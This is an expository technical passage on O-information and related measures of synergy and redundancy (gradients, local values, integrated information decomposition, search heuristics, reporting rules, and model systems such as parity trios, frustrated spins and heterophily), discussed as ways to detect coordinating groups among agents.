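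Overlap between groups also makes O-information harder to interpret. In the five-agent example, C obeys one parity rule with A and B and another with D and E. Each trio has an O-information of −1 bit. Two such trios with no shared member would have a total of −2 bits, but the five agents together have only −1. An observer can work out C's bit from either A and B or D and E, and this redundancy offsets part of the synergy. The two rules together also imply a parity rule among A, B, D and E, and that group has an O-information of −2 bits. Ranking groups by the strength of their synergy under O-information would therefore put this by-product ahead of both trios that the rules directly create.

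### Values for each member and each moment

*Gradients of O-information* (Scagliarini, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2022) assigns each member of a group a gradient. An agent's gradient is the O-information of the group minus the O-information of the group without that agent, ∂ᵢΩ = Ω(X) − Ω(X₋ᵢ). If an unrelated agent joins the parity trio, its gradient is 0 and the other three agents each have a gradient of −1, so the gradients distinguish the outsider from the trio.

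The gradients do not generally sum to the O-information. In the parity trio they sum to −3, because removing any member eliminates all the synergy and each gradient counts that full loss. For agents with one bit each, a gradient can range from −(n − 2) to 1. Adding a copy of an existing agent adds at most one bit of redundancy, whereas adding the last member of a large parity group creates all of the group's synergy.

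Gradients also fail to reveal the cancellation in the mixed trio. Any two agents have an O-information of zero, so each member's gradient in a trio equals the trio's O-information, which here is 0. In the five-agent example, the gradients are misleading because C, the member that both trios need, has a gradient of +1 and appears to add redundancy, while A, B, D and E each have a gradient of 0. Gradients for pairs, which measure how much one agent's presence changes another's gradient, do not help because they are all zero or positive. To find overlapping groups, an analyst must therefore apply the measure to small subsets and not just to the whole population.

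Scagliarini and colleagues found a similar discrepancy between single indicators and pairs in real data on the US economy. They analysed 14 quarterly indicators from 1959 to 2020 and kept only the gradients whose 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. Seven indicators had positive gradients, with employee compensation highest at 0.59, and only private domestic investment had a negative one, at −0.26. Yet the gradients for pairs were mostly synergistic, and gross domestic product belonged to four synergistic pairs despite having no significant gradient of its own.

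Local O-information gives a value for each observed pattern. *Quantifying high-order interdependencies on individual patterns via the local O-information* (2021) obtains it by replacing each entropy in the O-information formula with the surprise of the observed outcome, −log₂ p, where p is the probability of that outcome. The average of the local values over all rounds is the ordinary O-information.

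Suppose three agents all copy one coin in a random half of the rounds and follow the parity rule in the other half. The O-information is −0.28 bits, which suggests weak synergy throughout. The local values are 0.17 when all output 0, 0.75 when all output 1, and −1.42 when exactly two output 1. The last value can fall below −1, the limit for a trio, because that limit applies only to the average. The local values show that the average combines two kinds of round, but they cannot classify every round correctly. The agents can all output 0 under either rule, and the local value is 0.17 in both cases because it depends on the pattern of outputs, not on the rule that produced it.

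### The sense in which the balance is unique

*Characterising high-order interdependence via entropic conjugation* (Rosas De Andraca, Gutknecht and colleagues, 2025) justifies subtracting DTC from TC, rather than combining entropies in some other way, by using an operation that exchanges redundancy and synergy. This operation, entropic conjugation, replaces the entropy of any subset of agents with the entropy of the remaining agents minus the joint entropy. In a trio, it turns the information between A and B into the information between them given C, and vice versa. It also swaps TC and DTC, so their sum, the S-information, stays the same, and their difference, the O-information, changes sign, a property called skew-symmetry.

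In the preprint of this work, Rosas, Gutknecht and colleagues (2024) explain what the property means. Let uₖ be the average information between two agents when an observer already knows k − 1 others. Then Ω = Σ (n − 2k)uₖ, summed from k = 1 to n − 1. For three agents this is u₁ − u₂, and for five it is 3u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − 3u₄. Each early term uₖ, where few agents are known, has a weight equal in size and opposite in sign to that of the late term uₙ₋ₖ, where many are known. TC and DTC lack this balance because TC gives more weight to the early terms and DTC to the late ones.

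The uniqueness result applies to weighted sums of entropies that do not depend on how the agents are labelled and are zero when all the agents are independent. For three or four agents, the O-information is the only skew-symmetric measure of this kind, apart from its multiples. For five agents, McGill's interaction information also qualifies, and for larger groups there are more such measures. But at every size, the O-information is the only skew-symmetric measure for which the number of entropies grows in proportion to the number of agents.

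That is a good reason to prefer the O-information to other summaries of balance, but it does not make the O-information better at detecting units. Any skew-symmetric measure must give zero when the two sides mirror each other, so another formula of this kind would not remove the cancellation in the mixed trio. The work also supports reporting the S-information alongside the O-information. In simulations of eight interacting magnetic spins, two components resembling these measures explained almost all the variation between systems.

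### Groups over time

The measures so far compare outputs from the same round, but agents often respond to what others did in the round before. Suppose A and B each toss a coin in every round, and C outputs the parity of their previous tosses. The three bits within any one round are independent, so their O-information is zero.

Dynamical O-information takes account of the delay. Stramaglia and colleagues defined it as the change in O-information when an analyst adds a target's next output to a set of sources, after removing what the target's own history already predicts. Caprioglio and Berthouze (2026), in *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies*, give the formula for N sources X, a target's next output Y and its history Y₀:

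dΩ = (1 − N) I(Y;X|Y₀) + Σ I(Y;X₋ⱼ|Y₀)

With C's next output as the target, A and B together supply 1 bit and neither supplies anything alone, so dΩ is −1. Robiglio and colleagues avoid singling out a target by computing dΩ with each member as the target in turn and adding the results. A and B always toss fresh coins, so the terms with them as targets are zero and the total is also −1. Redundancy and synergy can still cancel, and Caprioglio and Berthouze warn about this for values near zero.

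Integrated information decomposition provides more detail by applying PID at both ends of a time step. For two agents, A and B, information can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic in the current round, and any of these four in the next, which gives 16 atoms. Suppose the agents' individual bits are random in every round, but their parity carries over from one round to the next. The one bit of information about the next round is then synergistic at both ends. If instead A's next output is the pair's current parity and B's next output is random, the information starts as synergy but ends up in A alone. PID with the pair's next outputs as its target gives 1 bit of synergy in both cases. The distinction matters in a search for units because a joint property of the pair persists only in the first case.

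The number of atoms grows even faster than in PID. Two agents have 16 atoms but only nine mutual informations to determine them, so the analyst again has to choose redundancy functions. Three agents have 18 × 18 = 324 atoms.

A simpler approach is to follow one signal that summarises the group. Rosas, Mediano and other researchers proposed a criterion for causal emergence in 2020, and it is the score from Riedl's experiment that shared information can make negative. If V is a signal calculated from the group's current outputs, such as their total, and V′ is its next value, then

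Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ;V′)

The signal V meets the criterion if Ψ is positive, meaning that V predicts its own future better than the agents' separate predictions added together. For two agents, PID shows why a positive Ψ indicates synergy. V contains no more information than the outputs it is computed from, so I(V;V′) is at most R + U_A + U_B + S. The separate predictions add up to 2R + U_A + U_B. Ψ is therefore at most S − R, so it can be positive only if there is more synergy than redundancy.

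Ψ can fall far below zero when the agents are clones. Suppose ten clones all output the same bit, V, which has a 10 per cent chance of changing each round. V provides 0.53 bits of information about its own next value, and so does each clone. The criterion subtracts those 0.53 bits once for each clone, so Ψ is −4.78 bits.

Suppose each of three agents outputs the same copied bit and its own random bit, and both the copied bit and the parity of the random bits carry over to the next round. If V consists of the copied bit and the parity, it predicts 2 bits of its future. Each agent alone predicts only the copied bit, so Ψ is 2 − 3 = −1, even though predicting the parity requires observing all three agents. Adding back the repeated subtractions would fix this, but the analyst would first have to measure the redundancy, which again requires choosing a redundancy function.

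A positive value can also mislead, because the choice of signal can create it. Suppose two agents never interact, each repeats its own last bit with a probability of 90 per cent, and V is their total. V's current value gives 0.69 bits of information about its next value, and each agent's current bit gives 0.27, so Ψ is 0.16. Ψ is positive even though the agents are independent, because V depends on both of them and information about a sum is partly synergistic. Dynamical O-information would be zero for a group of such agents because it first removes what each agent's own past predicts. So a positive Ψ is weak evidence of coordination unless it exceeds what independent agents with the same habits would produce.

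### Comparison with PID

When there is a natural target, such as the group's score on a task, the redundancy-synergy index is an alternative to the O-information and a full decomposition. It adds up the information each source gives about the target on its own, then subtracts the information they give together. With two sources, this is R − S. Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2024), in *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence*, prove that the index equals the O-information for three variables but generally differs from it for more. For example, if the target is the parity of nine coin tosses, the index is −1, while the O-information of all ten variables is −8.

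They also show that, given enough data, the index measures how much better a model in which the target influences each source separately fits than one in which independent sources jointly determine the target. Copying fits the first model, and parity fits the second. The index only compares how well the models fit, so it cannot establish that either is true.

For ten agents, the O-information needs 21 entropies: one for each agent, one for each group of nine, and one for all ten together. This is far fewer terms than a full PID needs, but estimating them still takes a lot of data. If each agent has one bit, the joint entropy of all ten depends on the probabilities of 1,024 patterns, and estimates from short records are biased.

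The main drawback of the O-information is that, unlike an atom such as {A,B}{D,E}, it does not identify specific coalitions. To find out which agents are responsible for a value, an analyst has to recalculate the O-information for smaller groups, and ten agents form 968 groups of three or more.

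## Searching for groups that may overlap

An analyst who uses a measure such as the O-information to list groups has to choose which groups to score and which to report. Faster software has made scoring much easier. Choosing what to report is harder, because a single rule among a few agents also makes many larger groups look synergistic, and the group with the strongest synergy may be one that nobody designed.

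### Scoring every group

A population of n agents contains 2ⁿ − 1 − n − n(n − 1)/2 groups of three or more. That is about a million groups for 20 agents and about a billion for 30. *THOI* (Belloli, Mediano and colleagues, 2025) presents software that scores many groups in parallel. On a laptop, the software scored every group in a 30-variable system in 5.8 hours. The paper estimates that an older package, the Java Information Dynamics Toolkit, would have taken about 17 years. But each additional agent roughly doubles the number of groups, so 40 agents would take the new software about eight months at the same speed.

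The analyst can instead limit group size. A hundred agents form about 79 million groups of three to five, which is manageable, but such a search cannot find a rule that binds six or more agents.

Much of THOI's speed comes from assuming that covariances between pairs of variables capture all the dependence in a group. It rescales each variable to follow a bell curve and then calculates every entropy from one table of these covariances. This can still reveal some synergy. For example, if C is the sum of two independent numbers A and B, then A and B are uncorrelated, but the table shows that they become dependent once C is known. In a parity group, however, every pair is uncorrelated, so the method gives an O-information of zero. Belloli and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss this kind of non-Gaussian dependence. AI agents often make discrete choices, which an analyst would need to study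 with a slower method that estimates the probabilities of joint outcomes directly.

### Greedy search and simulated annealing

For larger populations, THOI offers two heuristics, which score only some of the groups and may therefore miss the best one. Greedy search builds groups one agent at a time:

1. Score every group of a small starting size, such as all trios, and keep the best few.
2. Extend each of these with every agent it does not yet contain, and score the results.
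3. Keep the best few of the extended groups and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the groups reach the desired size.

If a greedy search keeps ten trios from a population of 100 agents, it then scores 970 groups of four instead of all 3.9 million. But it never removes an agent it has added, so it works well only if the best groups contain smaller groups that already score well.

Simulated annealing, which researchers have also used on brain recordings, can undo its earlier choices. Its name comes from the slow cooling of metal:

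1. Start from a random group of at least three agents.
2. Propose a small change. Swapping one agent for another keeps the size fixed, while adding or removing an agent changes it.
3. Accept the change if it improves the score. If it worsens the score by an amount d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
4. Multiply T by a constant slightly below 1, and repeat until the score stops improving or the search reaches a set number of steps.

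At a temperature of 1, the search accepts a 1-bit loss 37 per cent of the time. At 0.1, it accepts the same loss about once in 22,000 attempts. The search therefore explores widely at first but rarely accepts losses this large once the temperature has fallen.

Belloli and colleagues tested both heuristics on 100 variables in five unconnected blocks of 20. In each of the two synergistic blocks, one variable is a noisy sum of the other 19, which are independent of each other. In each of the two redundant blocks, 19 variables are noisy copies of the twentieth. Each type has one block with strong dependence and one with weak dependence, and the fifth block consists of unrelated variables. The contributions of the synergistic and redundant blocks cancel, so the O-information of the whole system is zero.

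Both heuristics searched for the groups with the lowest and highest O-information at each size, and both recovered the planted blocks. The most synergistic group of 20 was the strong synergistic block, and the most synergistic group of 40 was that block plus the weak one. The most redundant groups followed the same pattern. Greedy search found the most redundant groups after 20 repeats from different starting groups, but needed about a hundred times as many to find the most synergistic ones. Annealing found those groups with about a hundredth of the repeats that greedy search needed.

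The covariances that Belloli and colleagues give for the strong synergistic block help to explain why greedy search struggled:

| Part of the strong synergistic block | O-information in bits |
|---|---|
| The sum and 2 of its inputs | −0.002 |
| The sum and 10 of its inputs | −0.19 |
| The sum and 18 of its inputs | −3.6 |
| The sum and all 19 inputs | −7.3 |

So early choices have almost no effect on the score, and the last variable contributes about half of the total. In the strong redundant block, by contrast, the copied variable and two of its copies already score +0.21 bits.

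Even with more repeats, a search that reports one group per size would find the weak synergistic block only within the best group of 40, joined to an unrelated block. The weak block is never the best group of 20, because the strong synergistic block scores lower. The benchmark also does not test whether a search can find overlapping groups, since no two blocks share a variable.

A parity rule is even harder to find than a noisy sum. If ten of 100 agents obey one parity rule and the rest are independent, a group scores zero unless it contains all ten. A search that starts from small groups has nothing to guide it until its group happens to include nine of the ten. Starting with all 100 agents and removing them one at a time would avoid this, because the score stays at −8 bits until the search removes a member of the parity group. But that requires the joint entropy of 100 agents, which have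 2¹⁰⁰ possible joint outputs.

### Five agents and eight synergistic groups

The five-agent example from earlier sections does include overlap. A, B and D toss coins, C outputs the parity of A and B, and E outputs the parity of C and D. The planted groups, meaning those the rules create directly, are A, B, C and C, D, E. The five agents form 16 groups of three or more:

| Groups | O-information of each, in bits | Origin |
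|---|---|---|
| ABC, CDE | −1 | Planted |
| ABDE | −2 | Implied by the two rules together |
| ABCD, ABCE, ACDE, BCDE | −1 | A planted trio and one bystander |
| ABCDE | −1 | Both planted trios |
| The other eight trios | 0 | Independent agents |

Adding a bystander, an agent independent of the rest of the group, does not change the score, so each planted trio also appears in two larger groups with one extra member each. Half of the groups are therefore synergistic, although the agents follow only two rules.

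A greedy search that keeps two groups at each step starts with the two planted trios. Every extension of them scores −1, and the search never reaches A, B, D and E because it cannot drop C. Annealing can reach that group if it is allowed to add and remove agents. Starting from A, B and C, which score −1, it can add D and then E without changing the score, then remove C to reach −2. No step makes the score worse, so the search can take this path at any temperature, and it stays at A, B, D and E once the temperature is low. The more thorough search therefore ends on the by-product, while the greedy search at least finds both planted trios on the way. Improving the algorithm would not help, because A, B, D and E have the lowest score.

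### Rules for choosing which groups to report

The simplest rule is to report every group with a negative score. In the example, this gives all eight synergistic groups, including the four that each consist of a planted trio and a bystander. The rule may be even less selective for larger groups. Liardi and colleagues had to generate more than 1,000 random Gaussian systems of eight variables to find one with a positive O-information, but they caution that real systems may be less synergistic than random ones.

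Another rule is to report local optima, groups whose score gets worse with any single addition or removal. Local optima may share members, but here only the by-product, the group of A, B, D and E, qualifies. The two planted trios it overlaps do not, because adding a bystander to either one leaves its score unchanged. If the analyst instead fixes the size at three and compares groups that differ by one member, both planted trios are local optima, since every other trio scores zero.

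A minimality test deals with bystanders directly by reporting a synergistic group only if none of its subgroups is synergistic. In the example, it reports {A, B, C}, {C, D, E} and {A, B, D, E}. Reported groups may share members, but none may contain another, so the test can discard a real group. Suppose A, B and C each output two bits and D outputs one. The first bits of A, B and C obey one parity rule, and their second bits obey a separate parity rule together with D's bit. The trio scores −1 and all four agents together score −3, but the test discards the group of four because it contains the trio, even though the second rule involves all four agents.

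Marinazzo, Van Roozendaal and colleagues (2022), in *An information-theoretic approach to hypergraph psychometrics*, use a rule that can keep both groups. They score all groups up to a chosen size and estimate a confidence interval for each score by resampling the data. They keep the groups whose scores differ significantly from zero after correcting for the number of tests. They then compare each remaining group with its subgroups one member smaller, and discard the larger group if the confidence intervals overlap, because it shows no additional synergy or redundancy. The groups left form two hypergraphs, one for synergy and one for redundancy.

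When the scores are exact, this procedure finds the same three groups as the minimality test in the five-agent example. It discards the whole population because the population's score equals that of four of its subgroups.

However, comparing a group with its subgroups can make two unrelated groups look like one large one. Suppose six agents form two separate parity trios. All six score −2, while any five of them score −1, so the larger group appears to add synergy. The minimality test would reject the group of six because it contains the two trios.

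Marinazzo and colleagues tested their procedure on 27 simulated variables arranged in nine independent trios. It found the planted redundant and synergistic trios and returned no larger groups. But they searched only for groups of three to five variables, and the smallest group that could combine two trios has six.

They also simulated trios with weak links between them, and the procedure reported groups beyond the planted ones. In a design with three clusters of four linked trios, it found synergistic trios even when the planted trios were redundant or consisted of independent variables. In the simpler linked design, the redundant groups followed the pattern of pairwise links, but the synergistic groups were much harder to predict from that pattern. The extra groups reflect real dependence created by the links, but a reader of the hypergraph could easily mistake them for separate mechanisms.

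Neither the minimality test nor the comparison with subgroups can rule out the group A, B, D and E, because any two of the example's three parity rules imply the third. An analyst could work from the smallest groups to the largest and skip any group whose rule follows from the rules already listed, which would leave exactly the two planted trios. But if E computed its bit from A, B and D without using C, the probabilities of all outcomes would be the same, and the analyst would wrongly report C, D and E instead of A, B, D and E. Preferring small groups is therefore an assumption about how the agents work, which the analyst cannot confirm from the data.

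The number of by-products grows as more groups overlap. If ten parity trios form a chain in which each shares one agent with the next, 55 groups pass the minimality test, but only the ten trios were planted.

| Rule | Groups reported in the five-agent example | Treatment of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Negative score | All eight synergistic groups | Allows it |
| Local optimum, with additions and removals | ABDE | Allows it, but one group can hide another |
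| Minimality | ABC, CDE, ABDE | Allows it unless one group contains another |
| Comparison with subgroups | ABC, CDE, ABDE | Allows it, even if one group contains another |
| Smallest groups first | ABC, CDE | Allows it, but drops groups that smaller ones imply |

All five rules allow groups to overlap, unlike the exclusion rules in some theories of what makes a unit. Overlap can be common in practice. When Marinazzo and colleagues reanalysed 1,973 people's answers to an empathy questionnaire, they found that some questions belonged to several groups.

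### Summaries that do not list groups

An analyst can avoid choosing among groups by measuring how synergy varies with the number of agents involved. Varley (2024), in *A scalable, synergy-first backbone decomposition of higher-order structures in complex systems*, defines synergy as the information that an observer would lose if any one member failed, whichever member it was. For a pattern of outputs x, the amount is

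h₁(x) = minᵢ [h(x) − h(x₋ᵢ)]

where h is the surprise of a pattern and x₋ᵢ is the pattern without agent i. Replacing the single agent with every possible pair gives h₂, and so on up to the whole group. The increase at each step, averaged over all patterns, is the information specific to that number of failures. A group of five agents therefore has only five values, far fewer than the atoms of PID.

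Three independent coins have values of 1, 1 and 1. The parity trio has 0, 1 and 1, and its first value is 0 because an observer can work out one missing bit from the other two. By this definition, unrelated agents have more synergy than agents that obey a parity rule, so an analyst looking for coordination has to compare the group with independent agents. Varley extends the method to total correlation, which makes this comparison. Subtracting the parity trio's values from the coins' values gives 1, 0 and 0, so all of the trio's dependence disappears when one agent fails.

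Even after this correction, the values can fail to distinguish synergy from redundancy. The five-agent parity example has uncorrected values of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and so do five agents of which three copy one coin and the other two toss their own. The comparison with independent agents does not separate the two cases either. Both methods fail here because the formula uses only the least damaging failure of each size. Varley also suggests averaging over all failures, which would distinguish the cases. Losing one agent removes no information in the parity example but an average of 0.4 bits in the other. Neither version of the formula identifies which agents belong to which group.

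Varley's method also takes less computation than PID, perhaps by a wider margin than Varley indicates. Varley's figure for eight agents is about 4,140 divisions, the number of all possible partitions, but the formula requires only the 255 non-empty subsets. For large systems, Varley suggests using random sampling or annealing to find the least damaging failures. If the search misses one, some of the values can become negative.

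*An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (2020) had already proposed a summary with one value for each group size. For each size m, it measures how much someone could disclose about a target without revealing anything about any group of m sources. Medina-Mardones and colleagues instead treat the O-information values of all possible groups as a single signal and compress it into a few patterns, much as audio software represents a sound by its main frequencies. Their patterns take into account how strongly the variables interact at low orders. In a test on Haydn symphonies, they compressed the O-information values much better than the alternatives did. Such a summary could help an analyst compare two populations of agents, but the analyst would still need the individual values to identify the members of a particular group.

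## Model systems in which the true interactions are known

A list of synergistic groups does not show which agents influence one another. To find out how much it can reveal, researchers have calculated the same measures for model systems whose rules they chose. In these systems, members that interact only in pairs can form a synergistic group, and so can members that never interact. True group interactions tend to produce stronger synergy, but only under some conditions.

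### Pairwise rules that produce synergy

In *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) argued that a pattern in the behaviour of a whole group need not come from a mechanism that involves the whole group. Their example is a system of three spins, tiny magnets that point up or down, in which each pair tends to point in opposite directions. At least two of the three must point the same way, so the pairs cannot all be opposite at once, a conflict that physicists call frustration.

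Agents can also form a synergistic group when every rule concerns just two of them. Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and each tries to differ from both of the others. The best they can do is avoid 000 and 111, which leaves six equally likely outcomes. Their joint entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, so the total correlation is 0.415 bits. Each pair shares only 0.082 bits of mutual information, or 0.245 bits across the three pairs. The dual total correlation is 0.585 bits, so the O-information is −0.17 bits, which indicates synergy. The O-information is the same if A tries to match B and C while B and C try to differ from each other.

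A maximum-entropy model is the least structured distribution that agrees with a chosen set of statistics. Pérez-Reche points out that fitting one to pairwise statistics reproduces the frequencies of all eight outcomes exactly for the frustrated triangle, but fails for the parity trio. Every pair in the trio looks independent, so the fitted model treats all three variables as independent and misses the parity rule.

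This suggests checking whether a pairwise model reproduces all the joint outcomes, which is a stricter test than the sign of the O-information. If it does, the analyst has no need to assume a group rule. A failure to reproduce them is weaker evidence that a group rule exists, because Pérez-Reche notes that pairwise rules can produce a pattern no pairwise model reproduces when a system is out of equilibrium. AI agents that keep receiving new inputs are probably out of equilibrium.

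To measure how much synergy pairwise models lose, Liardi and colleagues generated random distributions with group dependence among three, six and nine variables, and fitted a pairwise model to each. The fitted models matched the original means and covariances to within 1 per cent on average, but their O-information was consistently higher and their S-information, the overall strength of dependence, was lower. Together, these differences indicate that the models lost synergy, and the loss grew with the number of variables.

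### Signs of correlation

*Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (Caprioglio, Mediano and Berthouze, 2026) extended the idea of frustration to Gaussian variables and to larger groups. The method classifies each trio of variables as balanced if the product of its three correlations is positive and antibalanced if the product is negative. The terms come from structural balance theory, which social scientists use to study friendship and hostility.

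For weak correlations, the O-information in bits is roughly 1.44 times the sum of these products over all trios:

Ω ≈ 1.44 Σ rᵢⱼ rⱼₖ rᵢₖ

The approximation therefore gives three variables an O-information of about +0.04 bits when their pairwise correlations are all 0.3, and about −0.04 bits when they are all −0.3. The exact values are +0.03 and −0.08 bits, because the terms the approximation omits lower both.

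Caprioglio and colleagues prove that a group is synergistic if it has an antibalanced structure, meaning that its members can be divided into two camps with negative correlations inside each camp and positive correlations between them. The proof covers only correlations that are not too strong, but a numerical search beyond that limit found no exceptions.

They also examined which interactions produce such correlations, using a model in which random shocks disturb the variables and the two variables in each pair influence each other equally. With three variables, synergy can dominate only if the influences themselves are antibalanced. For larger systems with weak influences, they proved that synergy can dominate only if some trios are antibalanced. For stronger influences, they tested every possible pattern of signs in systems of up to nine variables and found that systems with no antibalanced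 trios always had positive O-information.

The same relationship appeared in simulated spins and oscillators. It also appeared in real data on nine currency exchange rates and on activity in 229 brain regions, where every group whose trios were antibalanced overall had negative O-information.

Like the fast search software described earlier, any Gaussian analysis uses only pairwise correlations. Negative O-information in such an analysis therefore summarises those correlations and adds no information beyond them.

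Negative correlations alone could therefore make a group of AI agents look synergistic. Three agents that divide a task to avoid duplicating work would tend to be negatively correlated, but so would three rivals bidding for the same limited resource. The measure gives the same result for cooperation and competition if the correlations are the same.

### A rule about being different

The pattern of attraction and repulsion is fixed in these examples. Caprioglio and Berthouze asked whether agents could arrive at a synergistic pattern on their own. Each agent in their model holds an odd number of yes-or-no opinions, and two agents count as similar if they agree on more than half. Under homophily, agents become more like similar agents and less like dissimilar ones. Under heterophily, they do the opposite, so each pair tends to agree on about half of its opinions.

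A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight agents give to similar neighbours compared with dissimilar ones. Suppose there are three heterophilous agents with three opinions each, and α is between 1/4 and 1/2. Each pair would ideally disagree on exactly one opinion, for a total of three disagreements. But the total must be even, because on each opinion either all three agents agree, or one differs from the other two and creates two disagreements. The agents therefore settle for one disagreement in two of the pairs and two in the third.

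No rule refers to the trio, but the geometry of the opinions constrains it as a whole. Caprioglio and Berthouze's formulas give the following values when the agents always reach the arrangement that best satisfies their rule:

| Rule | Disagreements in the three pairs | O-information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily, α above 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| Homophily, α below 1/2 | 0, 3, 3 | 1.83 |
| Heterophily, α below 1/4 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
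| Heterophily, α from 1/4 to 1/2 | 1, 1, 2 | −0.34 |
| Heterophily, α above 1/2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.83 |

Heterophily thus produces synergy for only some values of α. When α is above 1/2, all three pairs disagree on most opinions, which makes the trio antibalanced, yet redundancy dominates. The sign rule for Gaussian variables therefore does not carry over directly to agents that hold several discrete opinions. The values of α at which synergy dominates also depend on the number of opinions. With five opinions per agent, synergy dominates when α is above 1/2.

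Simulations of 10, 30 and 50 agents, each with about five neighbours, gave similar results for connected trios. In mixed populations with an average α of 0.4, synergy dominated only when more than half of the agents were heterophilous. With an average α of 0.15 or 0.75, synergy never dominated.

Caprioglio and Berthouze also simulated 20 people split into opposing camps, then switched some of them to heterophily. When at least half switched, an index of polarisation fell from about 0.8 to about 0.33, the level expected of well-mixed opinions. The total dynamical O-information, which measures how trios predict their members' next opinions, became negative only when heterophilous people were the majority.

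An instruction such as "do not repeat what another agent has said" is a pairwise rule of this general kind and could plausibly produce synergy among language-model agents, but none of these studies tested this.

### Simulated group interactions

Pairwise rules can produce synergy, so the measures are useful for finding group rules only if group rules produce more of it. In *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems*, Robiglio, Neri and colleagues (2024) tested this with two simulations of 200 nodes. Each node had links to 20 others on average and belonged to about six trios with a three-way rule.

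One simulation was a model of magnetism, in which nodes point up or down. Linked pairs tend to align, and the three-way rule favours trios whose members all point the same way. The other was a model of social contagion, such as the spread of an opinion. A node can catch it from a single neighbour, and the three-way rule gives it an extra chance of catching it when both other members of its trio already have it, which resembles the payment that needs two approvals.

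Robiglio and colleagues calculated the total dynamical O-information of trios with a three-way rule, trios with only pairwise links, and trios chosen at random. All three kinds had negative values in the examples they compared, so the sign could not show which trios had a three-way rule. Finite records also push such estimates slightly below zero. But as the three-way rule grew stronger, the trios that followed it became significantly more synergistic than the others.

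The separation was measured as a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In the magnetic model, the distance between three-way trios and trios with only pairwise links exceeded about 0.5 only when the three-way strength was above roughly 0.5 and the pairwise strength was below 1. Above that pairwise strength, nearly all the nodes align and stay aligned, so their states carry little information and what the trios share is redundant. The information measure then no longer detects the group rule, even though the rule still operates.

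In the contagion model, the distance reached 0.7 to 1.0, again in only part of the range. The three-way infection strength had to be above 1, and the contagion had to be able to sustain itself. For example, if the pairwise infection strength is half of what would sustain an epidemic on its own, the three-way strength must exceed about 2.9 for the contagion to sustain itself. The signal persisted even when most nodes were infected, because nodes kept recovering independently and so never froze in one state.

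Robiglio and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, the sum of the transfer entropies within each trio. Transfer entropy is the amount of information that one node's state gives about another's next state. Across the whole range, this sum hardly distinguished trios with three-way interactions from those with only pairwise links.

They then used the measure to look for group rules. About 400 of the network's roughly 1,300 fully linked trios had a three-way rule. They ranked the linked trios by synergy and selected the top 400. In the favourable region, about 70 per cent of the selected trios had a three-way rule in the magnetic model and 90 per cent in the contagion model, compared with 30 per cent for a random selection. Roughly 120 selections were therefore wrong in the magnetic model and 40 in the contagion model.

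These are good results, but the procedure was given the map of pairwise links and the average number of three-way rules per node. Robiglio and colleagues report similar results when any three nodes could form a group, although the method still had to be given the number of groups to select, which someone observing AI agents would rarely know.

The observer also could not use a threshold from another system, because stronger pairwise links increased the effect of group rules on synergy in the magnetic model but reduced it in the contagion model.

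### Shared causes

Agents that never interact may still respond to the same events. Abril-Bermúdez, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior*, studied three variables that each accumulate random shocks, some their own and some from a shared environment. When the variables do not influence one another and each responds to the environment with constant strength, the O-information cannot be negative.

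Let λᵢ be the correlation between variable i and the environment. The correlation between variables i and j is then λᵢλⱼ, and the product of the three correlations is (λ₁λ₂λ₃)². A square cannot be negative, so the trio is never antibalanced, even if one variable responds in the opposite direction to the others. Balanced trios can be synergistic in general, but for correlations of this form the exact formula for O-information never gives a negative value. In one example, the formula gives 0.207 bits, and simulations gave an average of 0.205 bits.

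The result depends on the responses staying constant. Suppose news arrives in the morning and the afternoon. Agent 1 reacts only to the morning's news, agent 2 only to the afternoon's, and agent 3 to both. Agents 1 and 2 are then uncorrelated, but each is correlated with agent 3. If each half-day's news and each agent's own noise have the same variance, the O-information is −0.03 bits. Abril-Bermúdez and colleagues simulated a more gradual version. One variable's response stayed constant, another's faded, and the third's rose and later declined. The O-information started positive and became negative.

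Direct influence can have the same effect. In one system, the variables had constant responses to the environment, which favours redundancy, and one variable also responded to the current state of all three. A negative response to their sum, or to the products of pairs, produced synergy earlier and more strongly than a negative response to the product of all three, even though only the triple product is a genuine three-way interaction.

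The theorem also assumes Gaussian shocks, so it is a poor guide to agents with discrete outputs. The scheduling program from the first section gives three agents bits with even parity. It treats them the same way every round, yet their O-information is −1 bit. Synergy among agents that never interact therefore does not prove that their shared environment changed over time.

### Instructions, relays and aggregators

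Liardi and colleagues proved two results about how the direction of influence affects the balance. They call a system tree-structured if each variable depends directly on at most one other. The O-information of such a system is never negative. Two simple cases show why:

- In a chain, where each variable depends only on the one before, Ω is the sum of the mutual informations between variables two steps apart.
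- If one source influences all the other variables separately, Ω is the total correlation of those other variables.

Both quantities are zero or positive. Synergy arises when learning one variable makes others dependent, but in a tree, learning an intermediate variable can only remove dependence.

The opposite holds when several independent inputs determine one output. The O-information is then the negative of the inputs' dual total correlation given the output, so it is never positive. Suppose three workers, A, B and C, each vote 0 or 1 by tossing separate coins, and an aggregator reports the majority. The votes are independent, but an observer who knows that the majority is 1 and that A voted 0 can infer that B and C both voted 1. Statisticians call this effect selection bias or Berkson's paradox.

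Liardi and colleagues did not study AI agents, so applying their results to agents is an inference. The arrangements below are small examples worked out from the formulas. In these examples, errors are independent, and each instruction or question has two equally likely answers.

| Arrangement | O-information in bits |
|---|---|
| An instruction and three workers who each follow it 90% of the time | 0.73 |
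| The same three workers without the instruction | 0.23 |
| A relay of three agents, each copying the one before 90% of the time | 0.32 |
| Three workers who toss separate coins | 0 |
| The three coin-tossing workers and an aggregator that reports their majority | −0.50 |
| The three coin-tossing workers and an aggregator that reports their total | −1.19 |
| Three workers who each answer the same question correctly 90% of the time, and an aggregator that reports their majority | 0.69 |

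Workers that follow the same instruction tend to look redundant. Workers that never interact can look synergistic when the analyst includes their aggregator. This synergy is real, but it comes from the aggregator's rule and is not evidence that the workers interacted. It also depends on the workers being independent, because when they all answer the same question, their agreement outweighs the synergy that the aggregator adds.

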